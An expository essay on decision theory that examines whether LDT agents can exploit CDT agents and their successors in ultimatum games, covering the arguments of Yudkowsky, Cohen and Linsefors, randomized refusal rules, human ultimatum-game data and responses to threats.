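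A sceptic asked why CDT was special, since the aliens could make the same threat against the descendants of any other kind of AI, or against AIs designed by a particular person, and any of these should give in if war would be worse. The other participant replied that the difference lies in the aliens' decision to make the threat. If the target descends from a CDT agent, the aliens can be certain that the threat will work. If the target uses updateless decision theory, the threat might be worth little, because the target would consider how its answer affects the aliens' prediction, and therefore whether they make the threat. The participant said "might" because nobody had fully specified the updateless theory.

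On this answer, the aliens single out CDT's descendants because they expect those agents to pay, not because of a grudge. Ancestry matters only as evidence that an agent will pay.

### Yudkowsky's argument in 2018

Yudkowsky applied the same idea to the ultimatum game in a 2018 discussion. Michael Cohen had asked why a CDT agent free to rewrite itself couldn't make itself unexploitable before any dangerous rival appeared. In Yudkowsky's answer, the players divide the $10 to the cent. The argument can be set out in six steps.

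1. The LDT agent works out how the CDT agent makes decisions, including decisions about what to build.
2. It settles on refusing any offer below $9.99 from the CDT agent, and also from whatever the CDT agent builds.
3. The CDT agent foresees this policy. As far as it can tell, the policy has nothing to do with its own physical acts, so it takes the policy as given.
4. It compares possible successors. One that offers less than $9.99 will get nothing, and one that offers $9.99 will keep a cent.
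5. It builds a successor that offers $9.99.
6. The successor also ignores connections that don't run through the physical effects of its choices. If it builds an agent in turn, it reasons in the same way, and that agent pays too.

The CDT agent gets the facts right at every step. It correctly predicts that the LDT agent will ignore its attempt to become unexploitable. But as in the direct bargain, it doesn't factor in that its own readiness to pay prompted the demand.

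Cohen doubted that anyone could define "whatever the CDT agent builds", and Linda Linsefors asked how the LDT agent would know the successor's history. Even setting those objections aside, the result depends on what the LDT agent looked at when it chose its policy. The table gives the outcome in three versions of the game. In each, the successor is the Proposer and offers are again in whole dollars.

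| How the LDT agent settles its policy | What the CDT agent builds | Successor keeps | LDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By reading the finished successor's code | A program that always offers $1 | $9 | $1 |
| In advance, without studying the builder | A program that offers $9 | $1 | $9 |
| By simulating the builder | A program that offers $9 | $1 | $9 |

### If the LDT agent reads only the successor

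Suppose the LDT agent doesn't know or doesn't care who built the successor, and chooses its policy after reading the successor's code. The CDT agent can then build a program that offers everyone $1, just as a CDT Proposer could replace its own code with such a program in time. The LDT agent accepts the $1 and the builder's side keeps $9, so the successor has not inherited the weakness.

The successor has to be stubborn for this to work. If the CDT agent built a program that read the other side's policy and made the best offer in reply, the LDT agent would hold out for $9, just as it would against the CDT agent. The builder can predict this, and because its choice of code causes the LDT agent's response, CDT recommends the stubborn program. Fershtman and colleagues studied this setting, in which the other side can see the delegate's contract and responds to it.

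An LDT agent that knows where the program came from may refuse the dollar. The CDT agent built a program that offers $1 because it expected the LDT agent to accept. An updateless agent can therefore consider which policy would have led the CDT agent to build a more generous program, and follow that policy even though the $1 program has already been built. It would refuse the $1 if refusing were part of a policy that earned more overall. To work this out, the LDT agent has to predict how the CDT agent would have responded to other policies, so it can no longer consider the program's code alone.

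### If the LDT agent's policy came first

Now suppose that the LDT agent has already decided to refuse any offer below $9 from anything the CDT agent builds, and that the CDT agent can read this policy before it builds a successor. A successor that offers $1 would get nothing, and one that offers $9 would keep $1. The CDT agent builds the one that offers $9, so Yudkowsky's conclusion holds.

An LDT builder would have the same weakness, however, if the LDT agent adopted its policy without considering what the builder would do. The policy would then not depend on the builder's algorithm, either causally or logically, so the LDT builder would also take it as given and build something that pays. A fixed-demand agent, which always demands the same sum without reasoning, could win $9 this way from either kind of builder. The advantage comes from committing first, which is why such games can turn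 into commitment races.

The builder must also be able to read the policy. Chlass and Miettinen, who study commitment in an experimental ultimatum game, note that with complete information, commitment typically affects only how the players divide the gains. If the builder can't read the policy, it may build a stubborn successor that faces a stubborn Responder, and then both get nothing.

Suppose that the builder thinks there is a probability r that the LDT agent has already committed itself to refusing less than $9. Otherwise, the LDT agent will respond only to the finished code. The builder could consider three programs:

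| Successor | If the LDT agent has committed | If it has not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers $1 | $0 | $9 | $9 × (1 − r) |
| Makes the best offer against any policy | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Meets demands settled before it was built, otherwise offers $1 | $1 | $9 | $9 − $8r |

At r = 50%, these programs are worth $4.50, $1 and $5. The last one does at least as well as the others at every value of r. It applies son-of-CDT's rule to bargaining, giving in to demands that its code could not have influenced and resisting those it could have. This gives the builder a good reason to include the exception, despite its odd results with clones. But the program must be able to tell when the other side settled on its demand, and anyone bargaining with it has an incentive to convince it that their demand is old.

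### If the LDT agent simulated the builder

In Yudkowsky's argument, an LDT agent considers refusing any offer below $9 from whatever a CDT agent builds. Before adopting this policy, it runs the CDT agent's code to see how the CDT agent would respond. The simulated CDT agent finds the policy already in place, prefers $1 to nothing, and builds a program that offers $9. The LDT agent therefore adopts the policy. The real CDT agent then faces the situation that the LDT agent simulated and builds the same program.

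Here the builder's decision theory matters. Suppose the builder's code would produce a program that offers $5 whatever policy it faced. The LDT agent would see this in its simulation and would do best to accept $5. A CDT builder can follow this reasoning and may wish it had such code. But the LDT agent has already run the simulation, so if the CDT builder now sends a program that offers $5, the LDT agent will refuse and the builder will get nothing. An LDT builder would count the simulation as one of the places where its algorithm runs, so it would have a reason to build the program that offers $5.

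Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case has the same structure. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. The system has a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

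A system that would use this chance to make itself refuse such demands loses nothing, because the researcher can tell from the original code that the system will make the change, and so doesn't release the virus. A CDT system does not make the change. It reasons that the researcher's prediction comes from the original code, which it can no longer affect. Let p be its probability that the researcher will predict payment and release the virus. If it leaves itself unchanged, it expects to lose $100 million × p. If it makes itself refuse, it expects to lose $150 million × p. Refusing therefore looks worse by $50 million × p for any p above zero.

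Soares and Fallenstein calculate that when p is 1, the CDT system would pay $49 million to stop anyone from making the change for it. The system would see no benefit in rewriting itself even before the researcher obtained the code, as long as the researcher was going to study the original version. In the ordinary form of the blackmail, by contrast, the researcher has not yet stolen the code that the system is running. CDT then recommends committing to refuse, because the researcher will read the new code and be deterred.

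So a CDT agent can pass the weakness to its successor, but only if the LDT agent can predict the builder and knows which agents it built. Participants in the early LessWrong discussion disagreed about how anyone could get this knowledge. The sceptic could think of only one way for an agent to prove what code it runs: letting the other side's trusted hardware watch the code being installed. But an agent that had to supply the hardware would know what was coming and could rewrite itself first. The participant who had described the alien threat replied that a powerful enough AI might work out the laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe, then simulate events up to the creation of the other agent. Others objected that the AI could not learn from such a simulation which part of the universe it was in, and that quantum events appear to be truly random.

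An LDT agent that can only guess at the builder's code takes the same risk by holding out as one that doesn't know whether the Proposer has read its code. If the builder will either give in to a demand for $9 or send a program that always offers $5, the LDT agent should insist on $9 only if it thinks the chance of the builder giving in is above 5/9, the same threshold as before.

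## The objection that this would mean bullying every successor

An LDT agent can hold out for $9 against whatever a CDT agent builds only if it can tell which agents a CDT agent built. Michael Cohen argued in the 2018 discussion that no criterion for this will work. If the LDT agent makes an exception for any kind of agent, the CDT agent will build that kind, but if it makes no exceptions, it will bully almost everyone.

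### Cohen's dilemma

Before building a successor, a CDT agent can predict how the LDT agent would treat each program that would serve the CDT agent's goals. Suppose the LDT agent demands $9 from all of these programs except one kind, from which it accepts $5. The CDT agent builds that kind and keeps $5. In general, the CDT agent builds whichever program faces the lowest demand, so the LDT agent can count on $9 only if it demands $9 from every program the CDT agent might build.

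A CDT agent can have many kinds of successors. It can write a program that follows CDT, LDT or no decision theory, hire a programmer, publish a design or raise a child. Cohen concluded that an LDT agent that makes no exceptions must bully every agent born after the first CDT agent. Because some humans have already been causal decision theorists, this would include every AI system built from now on. Cohen asked whether a future LDT agent would leave another LDT agent only one cent because the other agent's human creator had a causal decision theorist for an ancestor.

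Such a rule would also hurt the agents that follow it. Two LDT agents created after the first CDT agent would each demand $9 from the other, and in the demand game both would get nothing.

A defender of LDT could deny that any human has ever been a CDT agent in the relevant sense. People who argue for CDT may still bargain like everyone else, and according to Yudkowsky, people become more likely to refuse an offer the further it falls below $5. But this reply only postpones the problem, because once somebody runs a simple CDT program, every agent created afterwards falls under the rule.

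### Whether there is only one son-of-CDT

Yudkowsky replied that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, and that CDT agents should tend to converge on building it. On this view, the LDT agent only needs to recognise that algorithm, not find out who built the agent running it. It can then take that agent's money as easily as it takes a CDT agent's.

There is some support for this, since a successor that gives in only to demands settled before its creation does at least as well as the obvious alternatives. Arbital adds that later programs inherit the same cutoff. If a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7am and its successor writes another program at noon, the noon program still uses 7am. So all the descendants share a trait that an agent reading their source code could look for.

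Cohen was not persuaded. The successor a CDT agent builds depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, including which adversaries the successor is likely to meet, so son-of-CDT could be almost anything. If the CDT agent expects LDT agents to treat some kind of program fairly, it will build that kind.

Yudkowsky's own distinction between fair and unfair problems helps to show when each of them is right. In *Fair problem class*, he calls a problem fair if an agent's payoff depends only on its choices and policies, and not directly on its algorithm. In his example of an unfair problem, an agent gets $10 for choosing X over Y because X comes first in the alphabet, and nothing for choosing X for any other reason, such as wanting the money. A CDT agent that expected its successor to face this problem would build that successor to choose alphabetically.

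It is plausible that all CDT agents would build the same successor, son-of-CDT, for fair problems, where only behaviour counts. But an LDT agent that demands $9 from a program *because* it is son-of-CDT creates an unfair problem, and a builder that foresees this has a reason to write a different program. The LDT agent therefore can't rely on all CDT agents building the same algorithm if it penalises them for building it.

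Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if the well-defined thing is the builder's procedure. "Build whatever has the best expected effects" is as definite as CDT, even though what gets built depends on the builder's beliefs. An LDT agent that knew both the procedure and the beliefs could work out what the builder would make. But it would then be studying the builder instead of looking for a known algorithm in the successor.

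### Recognising a successor by its code

If the LDT agent identifies successors by code alone, it needs to know very little beyond the code of whatever it is bargaining with, which it can already read. But the CDT agent can easily evade such a rule. Suppose the LDT agent demands $9 from any program that contains a cutoff like 7am. The CDT agent can leave out the cutoff and write a one-line program that offers everyone $5. If the LDT agent starts demanding $9 from that program too, the CDT agent can write a slightly longer version.

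The LDT agent could avoid this race by judging programs by what they do instead of how they are written. For example, it could demand $9 from any program that would ever offer less. The CDT agent then can't escape the demand, but neither can anyone else who writes a program that offers $5. Almost any author could have written such a short program, so its text is little evidence of who did. Cohen's dilemma therefore applies in full, because the LDT agent can close every gap in its rule only by applying the rule to everyone.

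### Recognising a successor by its ancestry

A rule based on ancestry closes the gap, because the CDT agent remains the author whatever code it writes. But to apply the rule, the LDT agent has to know who made each program, how the maker reached decisions, and who made the maker.

It also has to decide what counts as making a successor. A CDT agent could pay an LDT programmer to write its successor, or hire an existing agent instead. Cohen said that the objection came from a broader intuition, associated with Parfit, that little should depend on whether one agent is a continuation of another. The idea of a continuing self is even more doubtful for AI systems, which can split into several copies.

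Cohen later considered two narrower definitions of offspring. The first counts only agents whose goals resemble those of an earlier CDT agent. A CDT builder can't avoid this rule without giving up what it wants. But if any humans have been causal decision theorists, the rule means that nobody could ever build an agent with human-like goals that LDT agents would treat fairly.

The second definition counts agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, any that those agents made on purpose, and so on. It has to include these later generations, or the CDT agent could build a harmless-looking intermediary and have it build the real successor. Cohen objected that this still includes too many agents. If a researcher who contributed to an AI system is a causal decision theorist, used to be one, or had an ancestor who was one, the system counts as offspring as long as every birth in between was intended.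 Suppose that 2% of researchers are causal decision theorists and that a random sample of 100 researchers contribute to a system. The chance that none of them is a causal decision theorist is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so about 87% of such systems would count as CDT's offspring, whatever decision theory they ran.

An agent's ancestry alone therefore doesn't determine whether an LDT agent would bully it. The LDT agent gains from its demand only if the demand led someone to build a more generous program. For example, the grandmother of a system's designer may have been a causal decision theorist, but nobody would have designed the system differently because of that.

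### Recognising a successor by why it is tough

The remaining option is to ask why a program insists on a large share. Some programs do so because their builders expected an LDT agent to accept a low offer, or wanted to overcome its refusal. Others would have insisted on the same share whatever their builders had expected. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between a robot that someone designed to hold out for $9 and a field that yields little grain.

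To apply this rule, the LDT agent must work out whether the builder would have built a more generous program if it had expected the agent to refuse this offer. The agent can't learn this by reading the program, as a case with two builders shows.

Call the program Five. It offers $5 to everyone and never changes its offer. A CDT agent writes it in one case, and an LDT agent writes exactly the same text in the other. The Responder is the same LDT agent both times. It has studied the builder's code and is choosing between holding out for $9 and accepting $5 or more. The CDT builder can foresee this policy and writes whatever earns the most against it. The LDT builder is one that writes Five whatever policy it foresees, because it has worked out that a readiness to give in would invite the demand. (This is an assumption, since nobody has derived how two LDT agents should share the money.)

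| Builder | If the Responder holds out for $9 | If the Responder accepts $5 | What the Responder does with Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | Builder writes a program that offers $9; Responder gets $9 | Builder writes Five; Responder gets $5 | Refuses it |
| LDT agent | Builder writes Five; Responder gets nothing | Builder writes Five; Responder gets $5 | Accepts it |

Holding out earns the Responder $4 more against the CDT builder and costs it $5 against the LDT builder. If the CDT agent sends Five anyway, perhaps because it misread the policy, the Responder refuses and both sides get nothing. If the LDT agent sends Five, each side gets $5. The program is the same in both cases, and the Responder treats it differently only because of what each builder would have done if it had expected a refusal.

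Cohen called this treatment unfair in Yudkowsky's own sense, because the successor suffers for how it came into existence. He doubted the value of research that sets unfair problems aside. A similar dispute arose in the comments on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a post about an LDT agent that gives in to a natural rock marked "$9" but not to a copy that someone made for the purpose. One commenter replied that this game is unfair, so losing it doesn't count against LDT. The post's author answered that if playing against an LDT agent isn't a fair problem, LDT shouldn't count as a fair agent either. Calling it the best theory for fair problems would then be like calling a hare the best racer in a race that only tortoises may enter.

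In the case of Five, whether the game is fair depends on who the player is. If the player is the program, the game is unfair, because two identical programs get different payoffs. If the player is the builder, the game is fair by Yudkowsky's definition, because the two builders have different policies for what to write and their payoffs depend on those policies. Defenders of LDT can reasonably say that the builder is the player because only the builder has something at stake. But then their claim is about builders, and calling it a claim about "any successor" is misleading.

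This rule also offers an answer to Cohen's dilemma. Cohen assumed that if the LDT agent treats some kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent can build one. But the rule exempts only programs that the builder would have written even if it had expected a refusal. A CDT agent that can foresee the refusal can't get its program exempted by writing different code, because what it writes depends on what it foresees. Hiring the LDT programmer who always writes Five doesn't help either. If the CDT agent had expected the LDT agent to refuse Five, it would have hired someone else, so the LDT agent gains by refusing.

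The rule exempts most of the agents that a rule based on ancestry would target. Suppose a team that includes causal decision theorists designs an LDT system without considering how other LDT agents bargain. Refusing that system's offers would gain nothing, because the team didn't base its design on what it expected others to refuse.

A CDT builder can still get LDT agents to accept $5 if it has a separate reason to be tough. Suppose its program will meet LDT agents in some fraction m of its bargains and people who accept $5 in the rest, and can't tell them apart. Even if every LDT agent refuses, Five earns $5 × (1 − m) on average, whereas a program that offers everyone $9 earns $1. The builder would therefore write Five anyway as long as m is below 80%, and an LDT agent that understands this should accept the $5. This no longer works if the builder can write a program that reads its opponents'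 code. That program would offer $9 to LDT agents and $5 to everyone else, so LDT agents would again have a reason to refuse $5.

### Hidden and uncertain ancestry

All of this assumes that the LDT agent knows where the program came from. Linda Linsefors pointed out in the 2018 discussion that a successor has good reason to conceal its origin. It could trick the LDT agent into believing that it had always been something like an LDT agent, or leave that agent unsure. With the right changes to its own code, the successor would then escape exploitation.

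One reply in the early LessWrong discussion was that a powerful enough AI might simulate the universe up to the other agent's creation. Such a simulation would reveal the agent's history as well as its source code, including its builder's reasons. But a simulation can only derive what the LDT agent's existing evidence implies. If the successor has destroyed the relevant evidence, many different histories may fit what is left.

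The LDT agent could instead demand $9 from any program that can't show where it came from. If honest builders can easily prove how they made their programs, they will, and a missing record becomes a sign of CDT descent. If records are hard to produce or often get lost, the agent will also demand $9 from many programs that don't descend from CDT agents.

To see how sure the LDT agent needs to be, suppose that it can't tell where programs come from and must choose one policy for all of them. Let p be the probability that a program comes from a CDT builder that foresees the policy and has the program offer whatever the agent will demand. Every other program offers $5 regardless of the policy. If the agent refuses an offer, both sides get nothing.

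Accepting $5 always earns $5, while holding out for $9 earns $9 × p on average, where p is the probability that the program comes from a CDT builder. Refusing $5 offers therefore earns more only if p is above 5/9, the same threshold as when the LDT agent doesn't know whether a Proposer has read its code. At p = 70%, refusing earns $6.30 on average. But some CDT builders may fail to foresee the policy and send a program that offers $5. If only 80% of them foresee it, p has to be above about 69%. If fewer than 5/9 of them do, refusing earns less than accepting even when every program comes from a CDT builder.

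If all the CDT builders foresee this policy, they all send programs that offer $9, so every $5 offer comes from someone else. At p = 70%, the LDT agent refuses 30% of the programs it meets. Those programs get nothing, even though the policy was meant to target CDT's successors and none of them is CDT's successor. An agent that updated on the offer would realise this and accept the $5. The updateless agent refuses, because the $9 offers depend on its willingness to refuse $5.

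A test of ancestry would reduce this harm, even if the test was sometimes wrong. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time for both kinds of program, and the LDT agent holds out for $9 if the test indicates a CDT builder and accepts $5 otherwise. A CDT builder that sends Five would keep $5 only if the test was wrong, so it would average $0.50. It therefore prefers to offer $9 and keep $1. The LDT agent gets $9 from every CDT-built program and $5 from the 90% of other programs that pass. If p is the share of programs that are CDT-built, it averages $9p + $4.50 × (1 − p), which is more than $5 once p is above 1/9, or about 11%. With a test that is right 99% of the time, p need only be above about 1.2%, so the LDT agent can profit from targeting CDT's successors even if they are rare.

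The successor can resist by making itself harder to detect, even if it can't hide perfectly. Let d be the chance that the LDT agent detects a CDT-built program, and let D be the sum it demands from any program it detects. A builder that offers D keeps $10 − D for certain, while one that sends Five keeps $5 with probability 1 − d. The builder therefore pays D only if D is less than $5 + $5d.

| Chance of detecting a CDT-built program | Highest demand that the builder will meet |
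|---|---|
| 90% | $9 |
| 70% | $8 |
| 50% | $7 |
| 30% | $6 |
| 10% | $5 |

A demand for $9 fails against a successor that escapes detection slightly more than a fifth of the time, but a successor with an even chance of escaping can still be made to pay $7. Linsefors was right that hiding protects the successor, but imperfect hiding protects it only partly. These figures assume that the builder knows the chance of detection. A builder that overestimates its ability to hide will send Five too often, and both sides will lose money.

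### The claim that survives

An LDT agent can't take $9 from every successor of a CDT agent. If it chooses its targets by their code, the CDT agent will write its successor with different code. If it chooses them by ancestry, it wastes threats on agents whose designers never considered them. The demand works against a successor whose builder foresaw it and would rather meet it than get nothing, as long as the LDT agent has a good enough idea of where the successor came from.

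CDT agents are especially vulnerable to this, because they and their successors take as given any demand that their own acts could not have influenced. Yudkowsky was right about that, but it doesn't require LDT agents to bully everyone born after the first CDT agent.

But other agents share CDT's weakness. Yudkowsky expects an evidential decision theorist to offer an LDT Responder $9 too, and any successor it built after reading the Responder's policy would presumably do the same. So would a program written by someone who has no decision theory but prefers a dollar to nothing. And a CDT agent may not have to pay if it builds its successor without knowing about the policy, or hides its work well enough.

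## Refusing unfair offers without demanding everything

An LDT agent can take $9 from a CDT agent because the CDT agent treats the demand as given. Two LDT agents don't treat each other's demands that way, so this argument doesn't determine how they would divide the money. Yudkowsky considers what would happen if each did whatever it would have committed to doing. The Responder would commit to refusing anything below $9, the Proposer would commit to offering $1, and neither has an obvious way to commit first. The Responder would have a good reason to rewrite itself to accept only $9 if the Proposer would give in on seeing it do so.

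Nobody had derived a solution from scratch when Yudkowsky wrote about the problem in 2016, and a commenter in a 2024 discussion recalled Yudkowsky calling it open about a year earlier. In Yudkowsky's informal proposal, the Responder settles on a fair split, accepts anything at least that good, and refuses lower offers just often enough that the Proposer doesn't gain by making them.

### Armstrong's liars

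The proposal began as an answer to an impossibility result in Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper*. The result concerns procedures that choose an outcome based on two players' stated preferences. If such a procedure always chooses a Pareto optimal outcome and treats the players symmetrically, then in some games a player gains by lying.

The proof uses two games. Each option is a pair of utilities, with player X's first, and the procedure may also choose a lottery between options.

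1. Suppose the options are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). The procedure has to choose (0.95, 0.95), the only symmetrical outcome that is Pareto optimal.
2. Player Y now claims to value that option at only 0.4. On the stated figures, the Pareto optimal outcomes are lotteries between (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.4), and lotteries between (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0).
3. Any lottery that gives (0, 1) some chance would really be worth more than 0.95 to Y, so the lie would pay. To avoid rewarding Y, the procedure must choose (0.95, 0.4) or a lottery between it and (1, 0).
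4. Now suppose the true options are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). The procedure has to choose (0.55, 0.55).
5. Player X claims to value (0.4, 0.6) at 0.6 and (0.6, 0.4) at 0.95. The stated figures are now identical to those that Y's lie produced, so the procedure makes the same choice as before. That choice is really worth at least 0.6 to X, who would have got 0.55 by being honest.

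The liar has to know the other player's preferences. A commenter pointed out that economists already had results of this kind, such as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that under several well-known bargaining solutions, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any outcome that both players prefer to no deal by claiming that every other such outcome would be worse for them than no deal. For example, a player who could pass off every split except $9 to $1 as unacceptable would get the $9. If both players lie like this, they usually end up with no deal.

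Some procedures that aren't Pareto optimal avoid the problem. In Armstrong's example, the agents toss a coin and the winner chooses the outcome. Yudkowsky looked for a way to remove the incentive while wasting as little as possible.

### The 2013 proposal

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Over the four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

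Suppose an agent reads its opponent's code and finds that the opponent will cooperate in three rounds out of four if the agent cooperates in all four. The agent would get 9 and the opponent 14. Although 9 is better than the 8 the agent would get by refusing, Yudkowsky concludes that it should refuse, because if its code accepts such terms, everyone who reads the code will offer them.

The opponent may sincerely have a different idea of fairness. If it thinks 11 for the agent and 13 for itself is fair, a flat refusal leaves both with 8. Yudkowsky suggests accepting a bargain that is worse for both, such as 10 for the agent and 11 for the opponent. The opponent then gets less than the 12 it would have had under the agent's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by skewing its own idea in its favor.

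Armstrong replied with a less wasteful scheme in which each player gets what the other considers fair, here 11 for the agent and 12 for the opponent. But the opponent gets 12 however little it thinks the agent deserves, so it can cut the agent's share without reducing its own. One commenter noted that even slight malice or noise would then matter. A small penalty removes this weakness.

Another commenter proposed accepting the split of 11 for the agent and 13 for the opponent with 80% probability, and defecting otherwise. The opponent's expected payoff would be 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, and the agent's would be 10.4. Someone objected that this left the opponent no worse off than a fair deal, and the commenter answered that the agent could accept slightly less often. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised the 2013 idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

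### The rule for ten dollars

Yudkowsky takes $5 each as the fair split in the ultimatum game. One reason is that $5 is each player's *Shapley value*, the amount a player adds to the total, averaged over the orders in which the players could join. The first player to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each player averages $5.

The Responder accepts any offer of $5 or more. It accepts a lower offer of $q with probability

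p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

If the exponent were exactly 1, the Proposer would expect $5 whatever it offered. An offer of $4, for instance, would leave it $6 with probability 5/6. The extra 0.01 makes each lower offer slightly worse for the Proposer than the one above it.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
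| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

(Yudkowsky gives $4.98 and $3.32 for the $4 offer, having rounded the probability to 83%.)

Under the rule, the Responder accepts low offers about as often as it can without making them more profitable than offering $5. Refusing every offer below $5 would also make $5 the Proposer's best choice, but then both agents would get nothing if the Proposer thought $4.99 was fair and offered that. Under the rule, an offer of $4.99 succeeds 99.8% of the time.

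A CDT Responder can't follow the rule unless it binds itself beforehand, because accepting a $4 offer pays more than the $3.33 it would average by refusing at random. The rule also depends on the Proposer knowing about it, because refusals can't deter a Proposer who doesn't expect them.

A Proposer can protect itself in the same way against a Responder that holds out for $9. Yudkowsky suggests that it might offer $5, or offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. Under the second policy, the Responder would reject the $1 offers and average $4.50, so it would have done better to accept $5.

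The rule is designed for a single offer. A Proposer that can make a second offer after a refusal could start with $1 and then offer $5. It would keep $9 about 55% of the time and $5 otherwise, an average of about $7.20. The discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) includes a similar example and a suggestion to reject all early offers and apply the rule only to the last. But one commenter pointed out that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that their alternative was worse than they had thought. Nobody in the discussion gave a rule that allows honest second offers without also rewarding bluffs.

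### How people refuse

The human acceptance rates that Yudkowsky compares with the rule come from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). Calvillo and Burgeno showed 306 psychology students in California 20 offers each, four at every whole-dollar value from $1 to $5, and told them that a few of them, chosen at random, would be paid according to their decisions. The students also took a 17-question test of how well they resist intuitive but wrong answers. The "top scorers" in the table are the 96 students who got at least five questions right. Yudkowsky read their acceptance rates off a graph.

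| Offer | Rule | All students | Top scorers | Proposer's expected take from top scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | 26% | $2.34 |

The students refused offers of $3 or less far more often than the rule requires. But the top scorers accepted $4 too often, so a Proposer would earn 57 cents more by offering them $4 than by offering $5.

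These rates depend heavily on the setting. When Calvillo and Burgeno gave 184 other students a single offer of $2, 54% accepted it, twice the rate among students who saw 20 offers. A Proposer would expect $4.35 from that offer, much closer to what the rule gives. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2011) reports another experiment, with acceptance rates of 98% for an equal split, 45% for 30% of the money, 17% for 20% and 11% for 10%.

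Yudkowsky suggests that people may refuse unfair offers just often enough that the Proposer gets, on average, about as much as they offered. This punishes unfair offers more than the rule does, but it may make sense if some people are "doves" who accept nearly anything. Suppose most Responders accept $3 with 70% probability and doves accept it with 90% probability, so the offer is worth $4.90 to the Proposer with most Responders and $6.30 with doves. If more than one Responder in 14 is a dove, the Proposer earns more on average by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5.

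The rule itself is even more sensitive to doves. Offering $1 to a Responder who follows it costs the Proposer only 3 cents on average, while offering $1 to a dove, who accepts everything, gains $4. A Proposer who can't tell them apart should therefore offer $1 if more than about 0.7% of Responders are doves. If 10% are, the others can deter $1 offers only by accepting them no more than about half the time. The 1.01 exponent is suitable only where the Proposer can read the Responder's code or where doves are very rare.

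Yudkowsky also thinks people behave somewhat like agents who know that others are reasoning about them. His best evidence is *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), which found that people are much more willing to accept $2 when they know the Proposer couldn't have offered more. Someone who simply disliked unequal outcomes would refuse in both cases. An LDT agent would accept $2 from a Proposer who couldn't offer more, because no policy of refusing could have raised the offer.

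However, anger at a Proposer who chose to be stingy would produce the same pattern. Calvillo and Burgeno attribute refusals to quick, intuitive thinking, because students with higher test scores accepted more offers. The correlation was only 0.14, but a recent review, *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, also links reflective thinking with acceptance. Yudkowsky's suggestion could still be right if evolution gave people an instinct that works like the rule, but it is harder to argue that people refuse because they have worked out the strategy.

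### From offers to threats

Samin extends random refusal to threats. The target works out what the threatener would get from a fair outcome, then gives in with a probability just low enough that the threatener gets less than that on average by making the threat.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. The drivers could share the gains fairly by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each on average.

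Suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves with 97% probability, the committed driver expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2, so committing leaves that driver worse off. The other driver loses about 4 on average, compared with 1 from always swerving and 100 from never swerving.

The same method would weaken the nuclear threat that an LDT agent can make against a CDT agent. If the target gave in slightly less than 99% of the time, the threatener would get less on average than the $2 that mutual cooperation pays. When a threat would be very costly for the threatener to carry out, occasional defiance is enough to make it unprofitable.

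Not every unwelcome ultimatum is a threat in this sense. One commenter warned against ignoring a lender who will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. Samin's side agreed that this isn't a threat, because the lender would repossess in its own interest, not just to make the owner pay. Another commenter argued that even smart people should heed threats of criminal punishment, since the state benefits from making an example of offenders. The reply was that a society of smart people would overthrow a government that made unfair threats. That assumes they could act together, which a single offender can't count on.

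A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, raised a more general difficulty. A target that refuses regardless of what the threatener does gives the threatener a reason not to make threats, but a threatener that makes threats regardless of what the target does also gives the target a reason to give in. Random refusal deters only threateners who take the target's policy into account.

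### The $9 rock

The clearest example of an opponent that takes nothing into account is a rock with "$9" painted on it. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a demand game against this rock, in which a player can get money only by naming $1.

The post uses the rock to prove that for every agent, there is some problem in which another agent does better.

- **X always names $1 against the rock.** Consider the problem of playing against X. If X plays against its own copy, the two have equal expected payoffs and share at most $10, so X can't average more than $5. A $9 rock playing against X gets $9.
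- **X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock.** Consider the problem of playing against the rock. X gets nothing whenever it names more than $1, so it averages less than $1. A rock marked "$1" always gets $1.

The proof doesn't depend on how X makes decisions or how well it can predict its opponent. It shows that an LDT agent can have reason to regret its decision theory, since it can't always do better by imitating another one. For example, an LDT agent facing another LDT agent might wish it were a $9 rock, but imitating one wouldn't help, because its opponent would know that it had chosen to do so.

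Several commenters thought the result unsurprising, since for any decision procedure one can design an environment that punishes it. That is true, but the environment here is another copy of the same agent, and agents using a widely adopted decision theory would have to face such opponents.

### Natural rocks and built ones

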